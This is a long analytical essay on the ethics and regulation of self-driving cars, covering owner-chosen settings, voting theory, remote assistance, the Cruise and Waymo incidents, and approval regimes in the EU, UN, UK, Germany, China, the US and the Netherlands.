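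Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued, in a paper first published online in 2016, that letting owners choose their cars' settings would leave everyone worse off. Suppose two owners each face 4 units of risk when both cars minimise total harm. A protective setting takes 1 unit off its owner's risk and adds 2 to the other's. Each owner is safer with the protective setting whatever the other does, but if both choose it, each faces 5 units. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leads to a worse result for both. Gogoll and Müller concluded that the state should require a setting that minimises harm to everyone.

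The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that buyers would choose to protect themselves. The Munich simulations show a similar pattern, in which switching from the combined planner to the selfish one reduced harm inside the car by 0.51 and increased harm to others by 0.84. Cyclists and pedestrians are worse off than the players in a prisoner's dilemma, because they have no setting of their own to reduce their risk.

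Bracanović objects to mandatory settings that count only the number of lives. He argues that they treat passengers and pedestrians alike despite significant differences between them, and so violate the principle of justice that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. He doesn't think adding personal characteristics to the calculation would help. He expects no generally acceptable solution and would rather reduce deaths through better technology.

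His objection is weaker against a mandatory setting that also considers who created the danger and who has no vehicle around them for protection, as the Munich planner was meant to do. It doesn't support owner-chosen settings either, because an owner's preference for herself is not a relevant difference between her and a pedestrian. Better technology will make crashes rarer, but someone will still have to decide how much room a car should leave a cyclist. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue in a book on self-driving cars that the public must make such decisions, whether it likes it or not (reported by Hölzer, 2025, in *Enter Technico*).

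This still leaves room for some choice. An owner who prefers gentle braking or a scenic route imposes little on anyone else. Tesla's speed margin in Europe was different because it let the driver decide how fast the car would pass other people.

### What voting theory implies

Road users could also settle conflicts by voting. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, tested this on a simulated traffic light. When they trained the light only to minimise stops, it kept one road permanently green, which was efficient but left drivers on the other road waiting. They then polled approaching drivers every five seconds about what the light should aim for. If six out of ten want fewer stops and four want shorter waits, the light aims only for fewer stops under majority voting, while proportional voting weights the two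 aims 0.6 and 0.4. Korecki and colleagues report better overall results for speeds, stops and waits with voting than without it.

Majority voting can fail to produce a winner when there are three options. In the table of invented scores, the cyclist and the road authority both prefer staying behind to a wide pass. The cyclist and the passenger prefer a wide pass to a close one. But the passenger and the authority prefer a close pass to staying behind, so every manoeuvre loses to another by two votes to one. If the car compared two manoeuvres and then compared the winner with the third, the third would always win, so whoever programmed the order of the comparisons would decide the outcome.

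The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids all such trouble. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. It can't meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide.

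Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. It doesn't rule out a weighted sum or a worst-off rule, because these also use the size of the scores and compare them between people. Anyone who uses such a rule has to justify that comparison, for example by explaining why a score of 0.1 is as bad for a delayed passenger as for a frightened cyclist. A ranked list with the cyclist at the top breaks Arrow's last condition by making her a "dictator", meaning someone whose preference always decides the outcome. That may be reasonable when she is the only one who could be killed.

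Allan Gibbard proved in a 1973 paper that if a decision procedure doesn't involve chance, has at least three possible outcomes and has no dictator, somebody will sometimes do better by misreporting what they want. With the invented scores, the cyclist could turn the close pass into a wide one by rating the wide pass 0.9 instead of 0.5, which would raise the wide pass's sum to 2.2. She couldn't do this if the car calculated her score from its distance to her, but the groups negotiating the formula for that score, including manufacturers, would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

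Neither theorem shows that all methods are equally bad or that a fair compromise is impossible. The theorems also don't determine who should have a vote. Korecki and colleagues polled only the drivers approaching the junction, so a pedestrian waiting to cross would have had no vote under either way of counting.

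## Control of driverless fleets by remote staff, cities and emergency services

A pedestrian has no say in how far a driverless taxi's behaviour reflects her reasons rather than other people's, and the passenger can't take the wheel if the balance is wrong. Only the operator's staff, who may be on another continent, and the officials who have to deal with the car in the street can influence it during a trip.

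### Advice or driving

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time from another location. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal and leaves the driving to the software.

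In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for the truck company Aurora that its staff can't drive its trucks, and that a truck that gets no answer will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's reply also rules out remote driving, and describes a car that needs help getting back onto the road:

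1. The software is unsure how to proceed and sends a request. It stays in charge of steering and braking, and often solves the problem before anyone answers.
2. The request goes to a free assistant with a certificate for that kind of question.
3. The assistant suggests a path.
4. The software checks the path, detects a cyclist who is about to enter it, and waits.
5. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room. The assistant suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so.
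6. The assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request, from whichever car sent it.

A remote driver would have had to notice the cyclist on a screen and decide when to move. Connection delays therefore matter much more for remote driving than for remote assistance. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, while a whole exchange with an assistant takes seconds.

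Tesla allows both kinds of help. The table compares the two companies' letters, Waymo's from 17 February 2026 and Tesla's from 26 March.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff on duty | About 70 at any time, for over 3,000 vehicles | Not disclosed |
| Where they work | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, with about half in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Usual help | Answers and suggested paths, which the software may reject | Advice, a changed path, or a short nudge forwards or backwards |
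| Last resort | Prompting a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, never used outside training | Direct control, taken at 2 mph or less and limited to 10 mph |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the public the same staffing figure, which works out at about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty. Whether that is enough staff depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to disclose, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. If each answer took 30 seconds, one assistant could serve 43 cars only if each car needed an answer less than three times an hour. Waymo says that the number of requests reveals little about its software, because the cars resolve most of them unaided. That is a reason to publish both the number of requests and the number resolved unaided, though Waymo regards them as trade secrets.

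### What an assistant can answer for

An assistant who spends ten seconds on one request has a role in the car's behaviour. That meets one of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four tracing requirements, but the other three are harder to meet. Although she has trained for this type of request, she didn't follow the trip beforehand and won't see what happens afterwards. Even if she answers correctly, she can't brake the car. She knows that a mistake can get her into trouble, because Waymo immediately withdraws the certificate of an assistant who makes one. But Waymo also says that the software is responsible for all real-time driving, so it is unclear how much of the result she is responsible for.

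The remote staff member can probably satisfy the tracing condition for her answer, but not for the manoeuvre that follows. Someone else has to satisfy it for the manoeuvre, such as the engineer who decided how the software handles a wrong answer.

The NTSB found that a Waymo car in Texas passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. American drivers must stop for a bus displaying this sign because children may be crossing. Markey's office treats the incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice.

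It is good evidence against a broad version of that assurance. Software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it detects the cyclist, but it is much less able to reject a false answer to a question it couldn't settle itself. An assistant's mistake therefore gets through most easily when the car most depends on her help. A designer could require a second opinion near a stopped bus, or keep the car still whenever the sensors and the assistant disagree. Either measure would add a few minutes of delay and annoy some drivers.

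The problem also went beyond one assistant. Austin's school district counted at least 19 illegal passes of its buses by Waymo cars in the autumn of 2025, some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall that December. Blaming the assistant alone would make her a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

The assistant's influence is also narrow in terms of tracking. She is close to the vehicle on the proximity scale because her answer can change what it does within seconds. But the car responds only to her answer to a question that somebody else wrote. If she thinks it should always drive more slowly past schools, she has to persuade an engineer to make that change. Most of the control over a driverless fleet lies with the people who decide when a car requests help, what it does while it waits, and how many assistants are on shift.

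### What Cruise's car did and what officials saw

Regulators have more distant control, since they can take cars off the road. They can use this power well only if they know what the cars have done.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023, days after a state commission let it expand its paid service, its cars blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The only formal sanction available to the DMV was to suspend or revoke a permit. It negotiated instead, and Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet.

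On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over. Pulling over after a minor bump makes sense because it clears the lane for other traffic, but the car didn't respond to the overwhelming reason to stay still, which was that a person was under it.

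Cruise met officials the next day and played them a video. The DMV later said the video had stopped before the dragging. A law firm that Cruise commissioned reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show the whole video and let it "speak for itself", but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. Nobody from Cruise told the DMV aloud about the dragging, although more than 100 employees, including senior managers, already knew about it.

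The company lost its permits for driverless testing and commercial service that month and never regained them. In 2024 it paid federal penalties for incomplete crash reports, and in December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

On a literal reading, the tracing condition might have been met inside Cruise, where many people understood what had happened. Communication between the company and the regulator failed. The officials who had to decide whether the cars should stay on the road lacked the knowledge they needed for that role, and the people who had it relied on a video to convey it. If regulators count among the people in control, a company's duty to tell them the truth is part of the control system.

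### The night the cars waited

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before the car crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and those cars waited in place.

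The California State Assembly reports that the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car manually, and the rest eventually moved on. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, says that stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked crews on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that she remove the cars from the streets, and the company suspended its service.

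Each car's caution was defensible on its own. A mistake at a dark junction could kill a cyclist or a driver coming from the side, while a short wait barely inconveniences the people behind. But that reasoning holds only if an answer comes quickly and the other cars aren't waiting too. If 300 cars sent a request in the same minute and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants with nothing else to do would need a little over two minutes to clear the queue, and by then more cars would have reached dark junctions. Each new request adds to the wait, and the waiting cars block the ambulance.

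The cars responded to a human reason, the wish not to misjudge a dark signal, but not to reasons that arise only at the level of the fleet, such as a fire crew's need for one clear street. No single car's sensors could detect that 200 others had stopped, but Waymo's operations staff could. The company says it introduced the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting it to its current scale. The rule suited a small fleet, so the blackout exposed a failure to update it in time as the fleet grew, more than a flaw in its original design.

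At a hearing in March 2026, city supervisors pressed Waymo about its remote assistants in the Philippines. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director, denied that the assistants' location had contributed to the stalls. He is probably right, because an extra tenth of a second of connection delay can't explain a two-minute stop. The number of assistants may have contributed, however. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added. In January it had also declined to tell officials how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

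Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should help ambulances, but it moves some risk back onto people crossing from the side. Waymo says the 7,000 crossings passed without incident, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a rate of, say, one serious crash per 10,000 crossings. Waiting and crossing put different people at risk, and Waymo has made the choice between them both times.

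In the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove to regulators that it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake is a harder test because it could also cut the connection between the cars and their remote assistants. In the same article, Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures.

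### Powers for people outside the company

California has since given several outside groups some direct influence over driverless fleets. The DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out a 2024 state law. On 30 September the governor signed another law, SB 1246.

| Who | What they can do | From | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency crews and dispatchers | Reach a remote human within 30 seconds | July 2026 | An answer doesn't move the car |
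| Local emergency officials | Declare an area off limits to the fleet | July 2026 | No fixed time by which the area must be empty |
| Police officers | Issue a notice of noncompliance for a traffic offence | 2026 | No set penalty |
| The DMV | Limit a fleet's size, area, speed or hours | 2026 | Relies heavily on companies' data |
| Cities and counties | Sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle that blocks an emergency operation | July 2028 | Only after 30 minutes |

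The power to close an area comes closest to what tracking requires. When a fire chief has a new reason to keep a street clear, she can send an electronic message, and every car in the fleet should change its behavior. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. People sometimes describe this as clearing the area within two minutes, but a stuck car can't leave. On the night of the blackout, the rule would have helped most with the cars that were still moving.

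A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to fine, so the officer leaves a notice of noncompliance in the car. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer judged the driving dangerous. A company that doesn't may lose its permit, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026). But the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so it may never find out that a notice is missing. After Cruise, it seems unwise to rely on the company again to inform the DMV. The DMV can at least ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering, and no longer has to rely on what a company chooses to show in a meeting.

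The power to impose partial limits gives the DMV an option it lacked in August 2023, when it could only bargain with Cruise or shut it down. On 17 November 2026, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, calling the company's driving there an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo's cars could still operate on city streets.

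SB 1246 will require companies to send a local technician at once when a car blocks traffic or emergency access, and to tell cities where their vehicles are during a fleet-wide failure, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The technician requirement answers a complaint from San Francisco's officials that stalled cars turn firefighters into "default roadside assistance". The fines are a weaker measure because they apply only to delays above a 30-minute threshold, which Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. They would cover the ambulance that lost 40 minutes in the blackout but not a fire crew that loses ten, although ten minutes can decide whether a building burns down.

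Legislators also dropped some stricter proposals. A draft that the California Legislature analysed required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, and required remote assistants as well as remote drivers to be in the United States. With 3,000 cars in service, that ratio would require 1,000 people on duty, compared with Waymo's 70. Most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day, so the ratio was a crude way to prepare for rare surges in demand. The final law requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions, which is a better way to prepare for blackouts if "capacity" includes people as well as bandwidth. The location rule now covers only remote drivers. Waymo says it has none, so its assistants in the Philippines can apparently continue their work.

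Since 2017, Texas law has barred cities from regulating automated vehicles and has treated the owner of the driving system as the operator when a car breaks a traffic rule. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially and to file a plan for dealing with emergency crews. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Austin's school district could therefore count the Waymo cars that passed its buses and complain to the company and to federal investigators, but it had no power to keep the cars off the roads at school time.

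In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. It told them to make fixing this a priority, but there are still no binding federal rules on remote assistance.

### Who the crash rates count

Waymo's low overall crash rate could hide worse results for people outside the car. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues checked for this in a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities, and adjusted the human figures for injuries missing from police records. The researchers work for Waymo, which funded the study. Outsiders can check Waymo's side of the comparison fairly easily because the federal crash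 reports are public, but the estimate for human drivers involves more judgement.

The last column below adjusts the study's result for empty trips. Between 2023 and September 2025, Waymo's cars in California carried passengers for 32.3 million of their 61.5 million miles, so each mile of passenger travel exposed other people to 1.9 miles of driving.

| People hit | Fewer injury crashes per mile driven | Per mile with a passenger |
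|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 92% | About 85% |
| Cyclists | 82% | About 66% |
| Motorcyclists | 82% | About 66% |

The adjustment assumes that the Californian share of empty miles holds in the other cities, and it compares the driverless taxis with private cars, which rarely drive empty. Human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers, so the fair figure probably lies between the two columns. On either measure, the driverless taxis injure far fewer people on foot or on two wheels than human drivers do, which is strong evidence that the fleet doesn't achieve its safety by putting these people at greater risk.

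However, the figures cover only crashes. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists alongside the lower rate of serious crashes. The table leaves out cyclists who brake hard to avoid a car, and the children at the Austin bus stops, because no car hit them. Such incidents may affect trust. In a University of California, Berkeley survey cited by the California State Assembly, 72.5% of riders trusted the cars' safety, while only 51% of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco trusted automated vehicles.

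Even a crash that counts in the statistics may not show whether the car was under meaningful human control. In January 2026, during school drop-off in Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near the school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. If so, the car braked very well, but the comparison assumes that it was already going 17 mph. A car that responded to the reasons of children and their parents might have been driving more slowly past a row of double-parked cars at that hour.

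Crash rates also omit the harm caused by delaying emergency crews, which falls on the people waiting for them. If a patient dies in an ambulance blocked by a stalled taxi, the death is not counted because there was no crash. Before 2026, the DMV learned of stalled cars mostly from social media and the news. Companies must now report each car that gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it, how long it stood there, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But most of the stops in the blackout would not count under that definition, because the cars drove on by themselves.

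## What vehicle approval tests and what it leaves open

Cities and regulators can restrict a driverless fleet once it is on the road, but its vehicles must first be approved or certified. In Europe, an authority must grant type approval before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks afterwards.

A manufacturer can certify only that it meets existing standards. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the United States has no federal regulation for automated driving systems. Federal safety standards must be specific and objective, which suits brakes and airbags. An American robotaxi company therefore certifies its vehicles' equipment, but not how the software drives, such as how it passes a cyclist. NHTSA can seek a recall if the driving proves dangerous,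 but by then people have been exposed to the danger. A European authority has to judge the driving in advance, with much less evidence from real traffic.

### The evidence an authority examines

Galassi and Lagrange (2020), in *New approaches for automated vehicles certification*, reported on a 2018 European Commission workshop and concluded that physical tests alone could not cover the variety of situations an automated vehicle has to handle. The Dutch RDW suggested adding virtual tests and a driving licence for the software. The EU's regulation on driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), now combines documents, an audit, simulation, physical tests and reports after release.

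The central document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer might claim that its car won't hit people on crossings, argue that it detects them early enough to stop, and attach the test records. Under the EU regulation, risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. Because this definition uses overall risk, a fleet could meet the standard while shifting risk from one group to another. If annual injuries fell from 10 to 4 among passengers but rose from 2 to 5 among cyclists, the total would still fall from 12 to 9.

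Manufacturers set their own targets for acceptable risk. A footnote in the regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of operation, and allows other measures. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet that target, a company would need about 30 million hours of test driving without a death, which would take 100 cars 34 years of driving day and night. Because this is impractical, the authority has to rely on less direct evidence, much of it from the manufacturer.

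Vehicle approval also includes an audit of the company's safety management system, which covers how it finds and deals with hazards and manages changes over the vehicle's life. Spot checks then show whether staff follow the documented procedures. The audit is probably the most useful part of approval for tracing. An auditor at Uber before the Tempe crash could have asked who was checking the video footage of the test operators, which no driving test would have revealed.

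Simulation lets a manufacturer run a scene thousands of times with small changes, such as moving a parked van a little further forward each time. The approval authority has to judge whether the results are credible, since simulated cyclists do only what the programmers assumed cyclists would do.

Some of the physical tests have definite pass marks. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car that passed a parked van at 50 km/h and hit a child at 30 km/h would meet that requirement, although a car that responded to the child's reasons would have slowed down before reaching the van. The regulation requires vehicles to anticipate risks, including people who are out of sight, but its minimum test scenarios set no numerical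 standard for this. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this gap in the draft. It also wanted road tests of whether vehicles obey another country's traffic rules after crossing a border, since an audit alone would not show this.

The manufacturer has to monitor the vehicles after release and report on their safety. Each vehicle records events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and requests to a remote operator. It also records when it deliberately crosses a lane marking, but it has to store that record only if an event such as a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or an abandoned lane change follows within 30 seconds. The vehicle may therefore keep no record of a pass that frightens a cyclist without touching her.

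### The competent and careful driver

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for ADSs. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the principle behind them is that an ADS must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. This is an open norm, a legal requirement that states an outcome but leaves how to achieve and measure it open to interpretation. The competent and careful driver is better than the average one, who sometimes speeds or looks at a phone, but still needs time to react, as any human does.

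An older UN rule, Regulation 157, specifies how fast this driver reacts and how hard they brake. It covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The system should prevent any collision that the model driver could have prevented.

Suppose an automated car is doing 60 km/h when a van moves into its lane at 30. The EU regulation for driverless vehicles requires the car to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than:

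*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second, *β* is the braking the car can achieve (6 m/s²), *ρ* is the delay before it brakes (0.1 seconds) and *τ* is the time it takes to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). The result is 0.94 seconds, or a gap of about 8 metres. The model driver would need about 1.6 seconds after perceiving the risk, so the rule sets a stricter standard for the software than the model driver could meet. The duty applies only if the van was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

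Nearly everyone benefits if the car brakes in time, including the people in the van. The benchmark only has to specify how good the braking must be, and it does that well.

The benchmark is much less helpful when the car is behind the slow cyclist on the road with a solid line. Competent and careful drivers might wait or overtake, and the experts in the Delft interviews disagreed over the same choice. The benchmark can establish how skilfully the car should carry out either manoeuvre, but not whether the cyclist should put up with a close pass so that the passenger arrives on time. Regulation 157, in the text on Lexploria, a legal database, requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one". It has no comparable requirement for cases where protecting one person endangers another.

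Regulators can settle such conflicts, though, and in a few places they have done so with numbers. Hard braking in a shuttle bus could throw standing passengers to the floor. If another vehicle cuts in, the EU regulation therefore assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² when people are standing or unbelted. This changes the time at which the duty to avoid a collision begins:

| Difference in speed | All passengers belted | Some standing or unbelted |
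|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.90 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

For pedestrians and cyclists, however, the regulation assumes braking at 6 m/s² whether or not anyone on board is standing. In effect, it gives pedestrians and cyclists priority over standing passengers, and standing passengers priority over the people in a vehicle that cuts in. This order is defensible, since the people in that vehicle have its protection and their driver created the danger. But it is still a value judgment, and few of the people affected would look for it in the definition of a braking constant.

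The regulation sets a similar limit for turning into or across traffic that has priority. Other drivers shouldn't have to slow down at all, but if an automated vehicle does make them brake, their deceleration may not exceed 3 m/s². A regulator could also set a specific distance for passing cyclists, but the EU regulation requires only "appropriate distances", so the number has to come from national traffic rules or the manufacturer.

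The UN rules leave still more to the manufacturer. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the January 2026 draft. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposed in May that manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. They could compare the vehicle with a model driver or assess its behaviour directly. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the forum's guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft when the forum adopted them. Two manufacturers could satisfy the same norm with cars that behave quite differently around cyclists.

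### Who answers and who was consulted

Under the main regimes, someone other than the passenger must be responsible for a driverless vehicle. The regimes differ more in who that is and in who was consulted about the rules.

| Regime | Who answers for the vehicle | Interests named | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The manufacturer | Occupants, other road users, vulnerable people in particular | Member states; written feedback on the draft |
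| UN | The manufacturer | Safety of users and others on the road | Governments, industry, standards bodies |
| UK | An authorised company, plus a licensed operator if nobody on board is in charge | Road safety as a whole | 404 written responses to the Law Commissions |
| Germany | The manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and a technical supervisor | Human life first, including people outside | A 14-member ethics commission, then parliament |
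| China | In pilots, the operating company first | Safety, with more detail than the UN draft | Ministries and a technical committee with industry members |
| United States | The manufacturer | Safety, and fewer barriers to innovation | Anyone who comments on a federal notice |

The EU regulation covers driverless vehicles in set areas or on set routes, and cars that park themselves. If a risk to life is unavoidable, it explicitly bars the software from weighing people by their personal characteristics or putting the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside. The software should also take account of how vulnerable each road user is. A planner like the selfish one in the Munich simulations, which minimised only the risk to its own car, would be hard to reconcile with these rules. The rules concern life and injury, and don't mention the cyclist's comfort or fear.

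Remote operators in the EU may ask a vehicle to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, but they may not drive it. Manufacturers can register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that cap, starting with self-parking cars. For these cars, the manufacturer alone is responsible for meeting the requirements, even if another company runs the car park.

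Several of the EU's ethical rules resemble earlier German ones. In 2017 an ethics commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, published 20 rules for automated driving. One prohibits choosing between people based on their personal features, and adds that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people. A 2021 German law made some of these rules binding and required a technical supervisor, a human who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

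German law also comes closest to settling the case of the solid line. If a driverless vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and wait for the supervisor to decide. It would have to ask before crossing the line to pass a broken-down van, and it would have to stay behind a slow cyclist because it can continue lawfully there. The rule is clear and requires a human decision before any breach. But the supervisor may have as little time and as poor a view as Waymo's remote assistants, and the rule gives no weight to the passenger's delay, however long it lasts.

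Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how a vehicle drives itself. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for most offences committed while the system was driving. Companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information or give false information, and individual managers may also face prosecution. Such a law would have given Cruise's staff a strong reason to tell the regulator in words that their car had dragged a pedestrian.

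The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and for safer British roads overall. Ministers must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and road safety. Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had also considered requiring vehicles to be as safe as a driver who causes no accident through their own fault, or as one who is safer than average. Some of those they consulted thought all three standards were too low. Their report also discusses how fairly risk is distributed. Roads can become safer overall while becoming more dangerous for cyclists, so the principles would have to rule this out separately.

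Governments, the car industry, international standards organisations and others developed the UN rules, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Research bodies and campaign groups could contribute as observers. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States as supporters. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, was more cautious, and its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

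China based its national regulation on the UN draft but added more detailed provisions, according to its delegate at a meeting recorded in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). More detail leaves manufacturers less to interpret, but it does not necessarily settle conflicts between road users. Under China's 2023 pilot rules, the company operating a vehicle compensates victims when the vehicle is at fault, and can then try to recover the money from others, including the carmaker.

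In the United States, the main federal decisions of 2026 were about equipment. On 30 July, NHTSA allowed Amazon's subsidiary Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels, once it has state and local approval. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports a limit of 2,500 vehicles over two years. A proposal to drop the requirement for brake pedals was then still pending. Without a wheel or pedals, nobody on board can take over the driving. NHTSA says it is still creating performance requirements for the driving itself, so it has allowed companies to remove a means of human control before deciding what must replace it.

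Anyone can comment on federal notices, but some get few comments. NHTSA received 14, by its own count, when it revised its crash reporting rules for automated and level 2 vehicles in 2026. Crash reports are the main federal source of information about how these vehicles behave once they are on the road.

### The Dutch review of Tesla's supervised system

The new rules for driverless vehicles don't apply to Tesla's system in Europe, because a driver supervises it. UN Regulation 171, published on EUR-Lex, covers this kind of driver assistance and leaves responsibility with the driver. But Tesla's system does things that the existing rules don't permit, such as letting drivers take their hands off the wheel in towns. EU law allows a national authority to approve new technology provisionally for its own country, and the member states then vote on whether to allow it across the EU. ETSC objected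 in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appears to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171.

The RDW tested FSD Supervised for more than 3,000 hours and made more than 1,000 test runs of its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its figures. It has also required monthly instead of yearly reports.

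By June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents", a term the RDW's explanation doesn't define. At roughly the usual Dutch rate of about five deaths per billion kilometres, ordinary driving over that distance would cause 0.12 deaths on average. The absence of a death therefore shows very little about the system's safety, although the absence of less serious crashes would show more.

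Researchers have also questioned Tesla's own evidence. The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla compared cars driven by its professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. Tesla had not driven enough with the system to compare crash rates, so it compared substitutes such as hard braking and honking. A professional driver would probably brake more smoothly in any car, so a difference in hard braking can't be credited to the software alone.

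When it announced the approval, the RDW described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver strictly. In its June explanation, the RDW claimed only that the system is "at least as safe". In November it approved a change that warns inattentive drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. If reports after release prompted this change, they worked as they should. The change also suggests that the original monitoring, on which the safety claim depended, could be improved.

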